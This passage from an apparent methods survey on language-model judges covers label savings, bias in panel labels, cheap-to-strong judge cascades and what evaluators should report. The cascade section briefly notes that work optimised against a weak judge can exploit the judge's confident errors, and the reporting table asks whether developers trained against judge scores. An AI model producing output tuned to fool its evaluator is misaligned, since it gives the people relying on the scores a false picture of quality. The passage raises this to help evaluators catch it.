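For example, suppose a system fails 10% of its tasks, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the results. A judge that passed everything would have this error rate but give the evaluator no information. The most useful judge with the same error rate would catch every failure but also reject an equal number of successes, so half of its rejections would be wrong. Its squared correlation with the labels would be 0.44, so it could make each label worth at most 1.8 labels without a judge.

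In experiments with 2024 models, the factor mostly stayed below two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system. It clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof of the factor of two doesn't cover the judge in the 70% example, because that judge gets 87.5% of the criteria right, but each label in that example is still worth only about 1.9 labels.

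High agreement alone does not guarantee large savings or a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right 90% of the time can still overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its uncorrected scores rank two systems reliably only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge. Giving the judge a reference answer or a set of tests may therefore reduce labelling costs more than using a slightly stronger judge. Sampling separately from different kinds of work can also help a little.

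### When a panel supplies the labels

If a strong panel supplies the labels, the formulas still work, but they estimate the average score the panel would have given. Suppose a system truly meets 70% of the criteria, and the panel passes 92% of those it meets and 7% of those it doesn't. With enough panel labels, the estimate will settle at 66.5%. Adding more will make the evaluator more confident in that figure without correcting the error.

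Errors that the panel shares with the weak judge make this worse. They raise the correlation between the weak scores and the panel's labels, so the method appears to save more labels and the confidence interval narrows. Dorner and colleagues similarly point out that crowdworkers' labels also need correcting if their majority verdict differs from the truth.

Panel labels are still useful for comparing old weak scores with new panel scores. If the weak judge scored every system in an old benchmark, the panel can rescore a random sample of each system's outputs to provide an estimate of that system's average score on the panel's scale. An evaluator who wants to measure true quality can then have people label a smaller sample and use those labels to correct the panel's scores.

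The source of the labels also limits what an agreement figure can show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. The judges all came from a single model family.

### Letting the weak judge settle easy cases

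In a *cascade*, the weak judge settles the cases it is confident about and a stronger judge decides the rest. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer, but no explanation. They used the highest of these probabilities as JEV's confidence, and GPT-6 Astra decided when it fell below a threshold. In their timing test, 1,000 judgments cost about $0.04 with JEV and $12.18 with GPT-6.

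| Test | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 held-out pairs from two benchmarks | 31% | 0.9 points higher | 41% |
| 570 pairs from two new workloads | 74% | Equal | About 75% |

The cascade's 0.9-point lead amounts to about 15 verdicts, so it roughly matched GPT-6. The second test is more useful for planning. On its pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, so most pairs needed the stronger judge and the cascade saved only a quarter of the fee.

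A new kind of work may need a new threshold. Li and colleagues estimate that about 100 local labels are enough to set one if the evaluator chooses it cautiously, using the lower end of a confidence interval for accuracy. Choosing it this way reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

A cascade can't catch an error that the weak judge makes confidently. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, and on 1.5% when the better answer was. Work optimised against the weak judge is likely to cause the same problem, because the judge may confidently accept the artifacts that most need checking. A stronger judge doesn't always help. On general responses without a reference, Li and colleagues found that JEV agreed with 53.5% of the human labels and GPT-5.4 with 56.0%, although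 both were highly confident.

Graded scores cause another problem. Suppose the weak judge scores everything 8 points higher than the panel, and the cascade sends 20% of system A's reports and 60% of system B's to the panel. If the two systems are equally good, A will finish 3.2 points ahead because the weak judge scored more of its reports. Cascades are therefore better suited to verdicts with a right answer than to grades, unless the evaluator has put both judges on one scale.

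The strong judge is also worth paying for when missing even a few items matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items in a set. Correcting a cheap judge's bias was the cheaper way to find most of them, but finding the last few took a frontier judge.

### What to report about a mixed design

Readers need to know which judge produced each score to interpret a mixed design. The raw scores from each judge belong in separate columns, with any converted scores in a third. Each main finding should also be reported separately for each judge, because a count of wins can overstate the difference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges and seven measures to compare two small models that coach dental hygiene students. One model led in 29 of the 35 comparisons, but the rule for comparing the models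 showed no clear difference on any measure, and part of the lead came from the other model's answers being cut off.

DeShong and colleagues kept a local judge if its agreement with commercial judges was statistically indistinguishable from those judges' agreement with each other. They rightly warn that passing this test doesn't show the judges are equivalent, since a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. They also propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade the work without seeing any judge's scores.

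| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings, prompts and rubrics | A change in any of these can move the scores |
| How many verdicts were missing or unreadable, and what happened to them | In *Beyond Consensus*, repairing them cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 to 4.8 points |
| Which artifacts each judge scored, and how the evaluator chose them | Different samples can look like different severity |
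| The panel's combining rule and each member's separate scores | They show how far a single strong judge differs from the panel |
| Agreement between the judges and between repeat runs of each, for artifacts and for systems | A low figure may come from chance variation, and a high one from averaging |
| Any conversion, the data used to fit it and its error on other artifacts | A conversion can increase the differences it was meant to remove |
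| Who or what supplied the labels, how many there were, and whether labellers saw the judges' verdicts | Agreement with a panel's labels is not the same as accuracy |
| Confidence intervals that include uncertainty about the correction | The correction can add more uncertainty than the sample of artifacts does |
| Whether developers trained or selected the work using either judge's scores | Error rates measured on ordinary work may no longer apply |
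| For a cascade, the threshold, the share of each system's work sent to the strong judge, and the error rate in a random check of accepted verdicts | Systems may have faced different mixtures of judges, and confident errors otherwise stay hidden |
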